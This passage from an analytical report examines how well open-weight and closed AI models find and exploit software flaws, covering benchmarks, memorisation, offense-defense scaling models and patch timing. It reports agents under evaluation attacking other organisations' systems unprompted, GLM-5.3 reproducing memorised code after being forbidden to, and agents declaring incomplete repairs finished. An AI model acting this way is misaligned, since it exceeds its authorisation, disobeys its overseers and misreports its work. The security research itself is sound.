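The security company VulnCheck describes a maintainer who had a worse experience. Of the five findings the maintainer received from Mythos Preview, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. VulnCheck thinks that Glasswing's public ledger shows a similar pattern. It explains that a finding may turn out to be less significant when it reaches the maintainer because an attacker can't reach the faulty component, somebody has already reported the flaw, or the problem is outside what the project aims to protect. Five reports are too few to overturn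 a rate based on 1,752, but the quality of AI-written reports clearly varies a lot between projects. According to Lbath and colleagues, the share of reports confirmed ranges from about 5% in 2025 at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. They add that curl's maintainer found most AI-written reports invalid in 2025 but described a high volume of good ones a year later.

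Fixes came much more slowly than findings. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had passed 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and only 97 of the findings, about 6%, had a confirmed patch. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "fishy" that almost nobody had patched anything, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. The low number is less strange than it looks, because it clearly leaves out fixes that partners made in their own products; Mozilla's 271 alone exceed it. Glasswing was also less than two months old, and Lbath and colleagues calculate that in every year since 2016 the median coordinated disclosure has taken between 96 and 119 days to fix. Schneier's objection to the secrecy is stronger, because although maintainers need secrecy until they have a patch, outsiders meanwhile have to take most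 of the 10,000 on trust.

Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a similar point from sceptics, who noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but it does not help the case for open release, because if Mythos Preview is not exceptional, more models can do what it did.

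Agents had been finding new flaws for some time. Lbath and colleagues sorted published results by how much of the work a person still did, and excluded any result where most of the reports were wrong. AI agents did much of the reading, and two of the researchers then reviewed every dated entry. By this measure, agents could find and prove flaws without human help by mid-2025. As of about June 2025, companies that pay for reports through the HackerOne platform had judged 72% of 886 reports from an agent called XBOW to be genuine.

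The cyber precedent depends on what open-weight models can do, and their record is shorter. In April 2026, the developers of Google's Chrome browser confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. In October, another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported flaws in one production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports proved true. It worked inside a published scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. Lbath and colleagues treat these results as the points at which open-weight models reached unaided discovery, first at a capable level and then at an expert one. The results are also the closest thing to a direct observation of renewal, at least for finding and proving flaws. The models reported new flaws without an update to their weights, and a better scaffold can increase what a model finds long after its release.

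Z.ai's own figures are much larger and harder to check. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) relays the company's report of 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them medium to high in severity, and some were about 40 years old. When noze read the company's disclosure ledger on 18 August, it found details of 53 findings. The other 2,383, nearly 98%, were under embargo and still rested on Z.ai's word about its own product. Specialist teams at partner organisations had submitted most of the findings, and the totals do not separate their work from the model's.

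### From a flaw to a working exploit

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit building was hard enough for it, so Anthropic had the model look for zero-days and build exploits for them instead. Two harder tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, appeared soon afterwards. Both start from known flaws, so neither measures discovery directly.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages) and 193 in the core of Linux. University researchers designed the test, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped to run it. In each task, an AI agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, the agent must run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret string as evidence. AI judges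 then read the record of each success to check that the agent used the intended flaw.

With the usual defences switched off and a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. The only open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.1, solved four. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempted task, or roughly $260 per working exploit.

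Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on, such as loading a program at an unpredictable place in memory. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but Mythos Preview still solved 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 21, or 5% and 2% of the whole set. GLM-5.1 solved none. The V8 tasks also ran the engine by itself, and an attacker targeting a complete browser would face further barriers. On the other hand, the two-hour limit was arbitrary. When the researchers allowed six hours with the defences off, Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, made almost no progress after the first half hour.

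The agents sometimes exploited a different flaw from the one they had been given, which is better evidence of renewal than the headline numbers. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of the 226 cases in which it obtained the secret string, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw near the intended one. More rarely, it decided that the intended flaw was hopeless and looked for another by reading the code or even running a fuzzer. In such a run, the agent finds, proves and exploits a flaw that no person pointed out. Wang and colleagues caution that the programs were old versions, so an agent may sometimes have remembered a flaw instead of discovering it.

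ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8 and gives credit for partial progress. A model earns points for reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, then for reading and writing memory it should not be able to access, and finally for running its own code. A model can therefore score high while completing few exploits or none. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the successor to the model in the Chrome case, scored 32%, well above GLM-5.2's 24%, but completed none of the 41 exploits. The strongest closed models completed 20 on average.

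GLM-5.3 changed that a few weeks later. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's measurements, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, although both have the same base model and differ only in later training. Z.ai conceded that the model was better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double that of its predecessor, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). CAISI had already concluded on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

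The most detailed comparison is *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September. It counted only finished exploits, with no partial credit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), against 56 for Mythos Preview (14%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of six. So on this test, a model that anyone can download had caught up with one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release less than five months earlier. That interval fits the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI measured for slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The result does not mean that GLM-5.3 had caught up with closed models in general, because the best of them had by then moved far ahead of Mythos Preview, if the July count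 of 20 out of 41 is at all comparable.

Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and in its assessment it criticises Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. It benefits if readers find the model alarming, while Z.ai benefits if customers find it capable. Because neither company has much reason to understate what GLM-5.3 can do, the government assessments and academic work are more valuable than their number suggests. Still, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a free rival had matched their own company's model, and they acknowledged that defenders can use it too.

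Closed models have also found new flaws outside benchmarks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems. Lbath and colleagues note that Hugging Face, one of the victims, and the independent evaluator METR both confirmed this. Nobody had told the agents to attack those systems, and the incident was an alarming failure of containment. It also shows that a general model can turn unknown flaws in real software into a working attack.

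### The problem of prior exposure

The flaws used to test models usually have public advisories, patches and sometimes exploits, any of which may have been in a model's training data. A model can then pass by remembering the answer. Such memory helps an attacker break into unpatched machines, but it doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has described, so test scores may exaggerate models' ability to find new flaws in particular.

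Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a test in which the security company Irregular planted mistakes in open-source code and asked the model to find them. The researchers reviewed successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory had contributed to about 80% of them. A model that remembers the original file can find a planted mistake by comparing the two versions. This doesn't work when a programmer made the mistake in the first version, because there is no clean copy to remember. In some runs the memory supplied an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already worked out, so the figure does not mean that 80% of the successes were worthless. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, and cutting off internet access does not prevent it. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced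 memorised code after the researchers had forbidden it to.

The same shortcut was available for the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge. This is less of a problem for ExploitGym, because most of its flaws have no published exploit that a model could have memorised. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5.4 turned a crash in V8 into a working exploit, even though the crash was reported after the model's training data ended. The exploit failed when the defences were on.

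Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tried to remove the shortcut altogether by building five test environments around flaws with no public description or fix. Some were real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and the makers had not yet patched, while one environment was a protocol variant that the team had constructed itself. Seven combinations of model and scaffold each tried to exploit the flaws and to repair them, with three hours per task. Fixed grading programs, not a language model, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair also had to leave the software working.

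Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments (0.500 to 0.333 and 0.379 to 0.324). They were lower in the other three, where the highest repair average was 0.083 and attack averages ranged from 0.190 to 0.603. These figures don't support a general rule that AI favours one side. Attack and repair also had different criteria for success, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the size of either side's advantage.

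The open-weight models did very well. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.593 on attack, almost the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 0.600, and its 0.315 on repair was the highest of all seven models. Memory of public solutions cannot easily explain this, although Heldt and colleagues note that the training data may have contained relevant material even without a public solution. Kimi K3, which had finished no exploits on ExploitBench, averaged 0.519, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 0.133. Because the rankings change so much between tests, they probably depend a good deal on the choice of tasks and on the scaffold. The researchers chose software they knew well, and the averages for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each rest on only nine comparisons.

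Comparing these scores with the study's results on public flaws would not isolate the effect of memory, because the public tasks were easier in ways unrelated to memory. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs on 209 public flaws, but an attack there needed only to trigger the flaw, and the agents started with a diagnosis of the crash. Heldt and colleagues decline to make the comparison.

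After a defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18%. Some of those intervals captured a repair in progress and many came from the same session, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches. In another experiment, an attacking agent that could read each of the defending agent's code changes won 115 of 117 rounds, though that count includes repairs that broke the program or would not build. The agents also declared 12 repairs to the nonpublic software complete, but nine of them fell short of full marks. A bad patch often stops a single exploit because it needs to block only one route. The quality of the patch matters much more against a model that can look for another route.

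### What open-weight models have shown

The evidence is strongest for models' ability to recognise and prove known flaws. GLM-5.3 did this as well as the leading closed models on CyberGym. Memory may account for part of its score, but a remembered flaw is still useful to an attacker looking for unpatched machines. Open-weight models have also found unknown flaws in real software, as Chrome's maintainers and the October results with DeepSeek V4 Pro confirm. These cases involve few programs, and they show how many reports were correct but not how many flaws the models missed, which nobody can count in real software.

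The evidence on building exploits is good on tests but limited elsewhere. GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which uses flaws that others had already found. The study by Heldt and colleagues is more relevant because it used real, unpublished flaws, but it reports an average that includes partial credit, so readers can't tell how many attacks fully worked. Lbath and colleagues credit open-weight models with expert validation of flaws on real software, but they count both complete exploits and inputs that only trigger a flaw. None of these results shows an open-weight model finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and turning it into an exploit that works with the normal defences on.

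Closed models have found new flaws, and GLM-5.3 is close enough to Mythos Preview that it would be surprising if open-weight models could not do so at least occasionally. It is much less certain how often they can and how much expert help they need.

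## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

How often a model can find new flaws depends partly on how many are left. Suppose the company behind the PDF program runs a model over its code until the model finds no more flaws, and fixes every one it found. An attacker who then runs the same model on the program should find very little, even though the model hasn't changed. But if the model keeps finding new flaws however many the company fixes, the attacker can always find another. Much of the dispute over open models therefore depends on whether flaws run out and who finds them first.

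Security experts disagreed about whether flaws are scarce or plentiful long before language models could search code. In 2014 Dan Geer suggested that the US government buy up flaws at ten times the market price, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) explains that Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the government to corner the market, whereas Schneier thought they were plentiful. Each repair removes a noticeable part of what attackers can use if Geer was right, but almost nothing if Schneier was.

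### Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. They treat everyone who wants flaws fixed as a single defender. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The attacker gains a zero-day from each find that the defender has missed. If the two search independently, the defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the attacker's finds, so on average

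attacker's zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

When the attacker and defender both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more effort on both sides mostly gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more effort on both sides leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days, and with none when the defender has found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

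They find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half of a border does little good, because the attacker goes around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. Missile defence probably works differently. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and interceptors get in each other's way if a ship fires too many at once. If both sides keep adding missiles, more and more of the attacker's get through. Software is like the border only if defenders can find nearly all the flaws.

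The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides find flaws independently, programmers add no new flaws during the search, and the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds even if the two sides find the same flaws more often than chance would predict, or if flaws get harder to find as the search continues. The assumption that no new flaws appear is a bigger problem. They conclude that automated search would decisively favour defence if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear, which is a demanding condition. The model also treats a flaw as worthless to the attacker once the defender knows about it, but in practice the attacker can still use it on every unpatched machine.

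### A program with 100 flaws

If a program has 100 flaws and each side has a chance p of finding any given one, the attacker finds 100 × p flaws on average. The defender misses each of those with a chance of 1 − p, so the attacker alone knows about 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws on average.

| Chance p of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
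|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | about 0.1 | 9.5% |

A tool that takes both sides from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the attacker's zero-days from 9 to 25, while one that takes both sides from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts them back to 9. Openly releasing a model could therefore do harm or good, depending on how thoroughly people had already searched the program. A tool always helps the defender if the attacker doesn't have it. If the attacker stays at 0.5 while the defender reaches 0.9, the attacker has 5 zero-days.

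The number of zero-days the attacker holds depends on each side's effort as well as its tools. If the defender always finds twice as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker's zero-days never exceed 12.5, and they fall to zero once the attacker has found half of the flaws. If the attacker always finds twice as many flaws as the defender, the attacker's zero-days peak at 50.

The last column matters more than the average because an attacker often needs only one way in. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender misses is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100. Even when each side finds 99% of the flaws, this chance is 63%, because the two sides seldom miss exactly the same ones. Most organisations also run many programs. With ten such programs and p = 0.99, the attacker almost certainly has a zero-day in at least one of them, and p would have to rise to 0.999 to bring the chance back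 down to 63%. These figures exaggerate the danger in one respect, since they treat every flaw as a way in. In well-protected software, an attacker may have to combine several flaws, and some flaws are useless.

The same formula also gives the number of flaws an attacker has to find to expect one zero-day. That number is 2 if the defender knows about 50 of the 100 flaws, 10 if the defender knows about 90, and all 100 if the defender knows about 99. So the supply can run out in the economic sense, with each zero-day becoming more expensive, well before the chance of finding one gets close to zero.

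### Faster search and more persistent search

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume a fixed number of flaws that effort eventually uses up. Lohn and Jackson leave open whether that happens soon enough to be useful. In their model, the total number of flaws found levels off only if α, which measures how fast the search gets harder, is above 1.

Not counting the first week, the simple fuzzer finds nearly all of its 43 or so flaws within a year, and nine more years add less than a fiftieth of a flaw. People who report flaws for rewards find about 97 in the first year and 416 in ten years. Suppose both searched ten times as fast, covering ten years' work in one. The software company could run the faster fuzzer before releasing the program and remove practically every flaw that an attacker with the same fuzzer could find. The faster people would find 416 flaws in the first year, but they and attackers with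 the same skills would still be finding more at the end of it.

A tool can also become more persistent without becoming faster. If the people's α fell from 0.4 to 0.04, a case Lohn and Jackson consider, they would find about 270 flaws in the first year and 2,500 in ten years. In the long run, greater persistence uncovers more flaws than greater speed. Lohn and Jackson conclude that society probably gains from tools that only speed up the search, because companies can use them before releasing a program. They fear that more "creative" tools, which keep finding new flaws long after a program's release, would do more harm than good by giving attackers more to use and defenders more to fix.

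That advice depends on defenders never finding all the flaws. Lohn and Jackson see no sign that people are close to finding them all, and they do not model who finds each flaw first. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders need a persistent tool, because one that stops at the easy flaws can never bring them close to finding all 100. The two papers are compatible if a persistent tool is harmful while p is low and helps once p is high. The only remaining disagreement is then about how long the harmful period lasts, which neither paper estimates in years.

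### Whether language models exhaust a program

Language models look more like the persistent kind. In the AI Cyber Challenge, they found flaws that a fuzzer would not have reached by running longer. Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests the same. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus model had found 22 flaws in the browser before Mythos Preview helped to find 271. The earlier search had clearly not exhausted the supply, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the later model's greater ability, since a search also finds more when it covers more of the code.

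*Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026), a LessWrong post by a co-author of Epoch AI's article on Mythos, makes that point about Project Glasswing as a whole. The author argues that Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that earlier models had missed, largely because nobody had ever searched most of that code for them. The post describes the past as "sparse sampling", in which attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the world's software and rarely looked at the same part. Fuzzing did not change this, because people have to set it up separately for each program. A language model is much easier to apply widely, so the author expects a move to dense sampling, in which defenders find most of the flaws.

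The author's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and fuzzers, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws there. The guess relies on severe flaws usually being easy to spot for anyone who reads the right code, even when they are hard to exploit. The post lists exceptions, such as weaknesses in cryptographic protocols and mistakes that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The author is unsure how many of the protocol weaknesses remain to be found.

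If both sides found 70 to 80% of the 100 flaws, the attacker would have between 16 and 21 zero-days. That is past the peak of 25, so further progress would help defenders, but the supply would be far from running out. The 70 to 80% estimate could easily be too high, because nobody can count the flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Running a much stronger model on the same code after the fixes are in would be a good test. If it found another few hundred flaws in Firefox, the estimate was too high.

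An open-weight model should find fewer new flaws in an unchanged program over time, because the easier flaws are found first and the model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further. A better scaffold can revive the search, and the next model in the series may find flaws that this one could not. A defender who has fixed every flaw one model can find is safe from people who use that model in the same way, but has to search again when a stronger one comes out. The critics' picture of a single released model that never stops finding flaws therefore fits a series of models better than any one of them.

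### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Rediscovery, where two people find the same flaw independently, offers some evidence of how much of the supply defenders used to find. Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. For a typical stock of exploits, the share was 0.87% after 90 days and 5.76% after a year. Over the whole 14 years, it was about 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

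The security think tank BASIC objects that 5.7% a year looks too low and leaves out important third parties working on the same software. The data do omit anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. This omission matters a lot for Ablon and Bogart's question of whether adversaries also know the flaws a government keeps secret. It matters less for how often defenders find flaws that attackers already know, because a defender who finds a flaw normally publishes a fix.

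*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports higher figures, based on more than 2,600 flaws, mostly of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, but only 2 of OpenSSL's 57 flaws had a second finder. These counts tend to be too low, since people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. But many of the finders were looking for the same sort of flaw and reporting to the same company, which would raise the rate. Ablon and Bogart suspect that private exploit builders look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different methods, which would help to explain why Ablon and Bogart found a lower rate. Their rate is also the better measure of overlap between attackers and defenders.

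Two other figures are widely cited, an overlap of 9% in new software and 0.8% in mature software. They come from *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a 2015 talk by Moussouris and Siegel on a project by HackerOne and researchers at MIT, Harvard and Facebook. Threatpost makes clear that the percentages are results of the team's model of the zero-day market, not observations. Herr and colleagues point out that the team had published no formal paper on its methods and data. Ablon and Bogart give the second figure as 0.08% rather than 0.8%. It is safer to rely on the two studies that counted real flaws.

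The project's argument is more useful than its percentages. A defender gains most by finding the flaws that attackers already have, and HackerOne's summary, also called *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, concludes that better tools do this more efficiently than more searchers. For mature software in particular, it recommends paying people to build and publish such tools. This was an early argument for giving everyone good flaw finders. It relied partly on defenders using tools that the best attackers did not. Katie Moussouris, then at HackerOne, said that the best offensive researchers were so skilled that they did not use tools. A free tool therefore helped defenders catch up. Language models may remove this difference, because attackers now use them too.

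In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender finds a share p of all flaws, and the same share of the flaws the attacker finds. Overlaps of 6 to 22% would therefore put p between 0.06 and 0.22, on the side of the peak where better tools for everyone help attackers. Even RAND's 40% over 14 years is below the halfway point. The comparison is rough, because the studies measure overlap during a limited period while programmers keep changing the code. Still, these were some of the most carefully examined programs in the world, and most software gets far less attention. The historical evidence therefore supports the critics' view that a powerful open model would at first help attackers against software that nobody has searched thoroughly. If Mythos Preview really has found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in some programs, those programs are now past the peak, where better tools for everyone help defenders.

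Herr and colleagues suggest that overlap can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two models independently search the same unpatched program and each finds 50 flaws, 25 of them the same. Each model has found half of what the other found, so each has probably found about half of all the flaws, and the total is about 100. If only 5 were the same, the total would be about 500. The estimate is too low when both models tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, as models trained on much the same material may well do.

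### Two users of the same model

However, similar blind spots help defenders. If attacker and defender each find 50 of the 100 flaws independently, the attacker has 25 zero-days. That falls to 5 if they run the same model and 90% of their finds coincide. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe expected highly optimised tools to produce more overlap than people working in their own ways, and thought this might offset some of the attackers' early advantage. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* also suggests that two people reviewing the same code with the same model would probably find much the same flaws.

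The post offers this as an intuition, without measurements, and there are reasons to doubt it. A language model's output varies from run to run and depends on the instructions and the scaffold. Attackers can also avoid overlap on purpose. The post says they already focus on code that fuzzers have not covered, which they can look up for many open-source projects because OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing service, reports what it has tested. With AI, they could look for projects whose maintainers cannot afford to run a large model, or spend more on each file than a maintainer would.

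High overlap would support open release only if defenders run the model on the software in question and fix what it finds before attackers use it. An open model at least lets defenders run it. A closed model can also produce overlap, but only for software whose makers have access to the model. A model that only an attacker has, such as one that a hostile government keeps to itself, produces none.

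### New code and the patches it needs

Programmers add new flaws all the time, so a defender can exhaust the supply only in a program that has stopped changing. In a program that is still changing, the number of flaws left settles at a level that depends on what share of them each search finds and how fast programmers add new ones. Suppose a program gains five flaws a month and the defender searches it once a month. If each search finds half of the flaws present, the number left after a search settles at five, because the search removes half of the five old flaws and five new ones. If each search finds 90%, about 0.6 of a flaw is left on average. If it finds only 10%, 45 are left. Doubling the rate of new flaws doubles each of these numbers.

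In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier observed that the software AI produces on demand is generally full of flaws, partly because models write insecure code and partly because the people who ask for it do not understand security. He expects models to improve, although they were trained on huge amounts of badly written code. He also thinks that these flaws will often be harder to attack. A small program that a model writes for one office is not on sale, so an outsider usually cannot get a copy to analyse, and if the user deletes it after a week, its flaws disappear with it. This protection ends when someone uploads the program to a shared library.

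A company gains most by searching new code for flaws before release, because a flaw that never reaches users needs no patch on their machines. Models seem suited to this work, since those in the AI Cyber Challenge were good at finding flaws that recent changes had introduced. The old flaws that Mythos Preview found were already on users' machines, where each discovery starts another race to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

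The exposure sum for Metasploit also applies here, with the model in place of the contributors. If the model finds one new flaw every 30 days and the patching half-life is 30 days, the number of exposures on N machines again approaches 2N just after each find, counting a machine once for each flaw it still has. This total never approaches zero, even though almost every machine eventually gets the patch for each flaw. If each machine installs patches at random, regardless of its patching record, about 71% of machines still have at least one of the flaws on the day before the next find. In practice, the same machines tend to be late every time, so fewer machines are exposed, but each is exposed to more flaws.

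More generally, if a flaw is found every d days and the half-life is h days, the peak approaches N / (1 − 2^(−d/h)). If d is 30 and h is 100, the half-life that Lohn and Jackson estimate, the peak is 5.3N. Patching five times as fast would lower it to 1.5N. For a single flaw, Lohn and Jackson estimate that the same speed-up would lower the peak by only about 25%. Faster patching therefore helps much more when finds keep coming, because it also clears the backlog.

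The sum overstates the work in one way, because companies often fix many flaws in one update, as Mozilla did with the 271. Installing that update is no harder for the user than installing one that fixes a single flaw. And if finds become rare, the exposures become short and isolated. With one find a year and a half-life of 30 days, all N machines are exposed on the day the patch comes out, but only about 0.02% remain exposed by the next find. Defenders therefore get long periods with few exposed machines well before the supply of flaws runs out.

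### Schneier's forecast of nearly flawless code

Schneier once thought flaws were plentiful, but in the 2026 essay he argues that AI could make them scarce. Attackers and defenders can both use a model to find a flaw, but once a defender fixes it, attackers can never use it again. He imagines companies routinely running such tools as they write software. He considers perfect software impossible, but thinks the code "could be without any easily findable vulnerabilities", or even "essentially vulnerability-free" if the technology became very good. The remaining flaws would be subtle and take a lot of computing to find. Defenders could share that work, while attackers would save their few zero-days for valuable targets or use them quickly before a patch came.

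Schneier's essay is deliberately optimistic, and he lists the conditions for his forecast. Models would have to write secure code reliably and repair flaws as well as they find them, and customers would have to install the repairs. He doubts that models will repair flaws that well, since a repair takes a broader understanding of the program and more testing. The rejected patches in the AI Cyber Challenge and the incomplete repairs that Heldt and colleagues recorded in 2026 suggest that his doubt was reasonable. His forecast is much more plausible for a browser with a large security team than for software in general.

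The strongest objection concerns software that nobody maintains. Much of the software in cars, cameras, refrigerators, power grids and pipelines is old, and Schneier himself says that a lot of it has no security team and some of it cannot be patched. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* adds devices that the original project no longer supports and abandoned programs that many systems still use. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in such software "immortal" because the maker will never fix them.

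Nobody repairs this software, so the attacker keeps every flaw found. In the 100-flaw example, the number therefore has no peak and rises from 10 at p = 0.1 to 50, 90 and 99 as the tools improve. A finite supply gives no protection, because an attacker who has found all 100 flaws can go on using them. As a fallback, Schneier suggests placing an AI system in front of old software to inspect incoming data and block attacks, which he rates as less effective than repair but still valuable. Without such a system, the machines stay open to attack until their owners replace them. A model that can find no more flaws in an up-to-date browser could therefore remain dangerous for many years to a factory or water company that runs old equipment.

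## How quickly a published fix becomes an attack

Attackers can also skip the search for new flaws and start from the fixes that software makers publish. A fix shows where the flaw was, and the flaw remains on every machine without the fix. The patch gap is the time between when outsiders can first see a fix and when it reaches users' machines. Premise 5 of the cyber precedent, that fixes reach most machines before most attackers can act, holds only if building an attack from a fix takes longer than the patch gap.

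### Why a fix reveals the flaw

Suppose the PDF program never checked the length of a document's title, so a very long title could overwrite part of the computer's memory. The patch adds that check. Anyone who compares the old code with the new code can see the check and guess what went wrong without it. Security specialists call this patch diffing. It narrows the attacker's search from the whole program to a few lines, though the attacker still has to pick out the security fix from the other changes, trigger the flaw in the old version and build an exploit.

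In an open-source project such as Firefox, a fix appears in the public code days or weeks before the release that contains it. Ordinary users can't install the fix until that release, and each machine stays vulnerable until its owner updates. Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows secret, so outsiders usually see a fix only when the update comes out. They then have to compare the old and new compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code.

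Maintainers have long tried to slow down people who read security fixes to find the flaws behind them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the training company PentesterLab, writes that other projects have buried fixes among renamed variables and moved code. This worked because few people would read thousands of changed lines to find the few that mattered. Nyffenegger doubts that it still works, because language models don't get tired of reading.

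A rumour of a flaw may be enough for an AI agent to find an exploit. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers open-source developer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from publicly available clues. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy's account of one case, in which he knew only roughly what a flaw was about and his own agents found the exploit. He could have used it well before the patch was public.

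### The pace before AI agents

In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. WannaCry was not unusually slow in appearing 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the venture capital firm a16z, cites RAND's study of zero-days, in which professionals needed a median of 22 days to build an exploit.

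Ezra and Zhang also cite Mandiant's figures for the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack. That average was 63 days in 2018–19, but it had dropped to about half of that by 2021–22 and to only 5 days by 2023. In 2024 the average attack came one day before disclosure, and in 2025 seven days before. The average could fall below zero only because many attackers used zero-days, so the series combines faster attacks on published flaws with more attacks on unpublished ones. Ezra and Zhang also point out that attackers had overtaken patching before AI agents existed, so the series is weak evidence of what AI has changed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation, but experiments that give a model a patch and time how long it takes to produce an attack are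 easier to interpret.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six of the company's models 18 security fixes for the Firefox engine that runs code in web pages. Mozilla had shipped the fixes in February and March. For each fix, the models received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the change. They had no internet access and no description of the flaw. To count as a success, an exploit had to read a secret file that the engine's protections should have kept out of reach, and it had to fail on the repaired version.

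Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built working exploits for eight in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The version of Firefox that fixed that flaw came out 18 days after the fix became public, so an attacker with the model could have used the exploit for nearly all of that time. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offered to the public, triggered 11 flaws and exploited two with its safeguards off.

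The times somewhat understate how long a typical attempt takes, because each combines the fastest of three attempts at triggering the flaw with the fastest of three at exploiting it. But an attacker could run several attempts at once. A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested the engine without the rest of the browser, as in ExploitGym's V8 tasks. The fixes had also been public for at least 90 days, so the 18-day lead is a reconstruction of what an attacker could have done.

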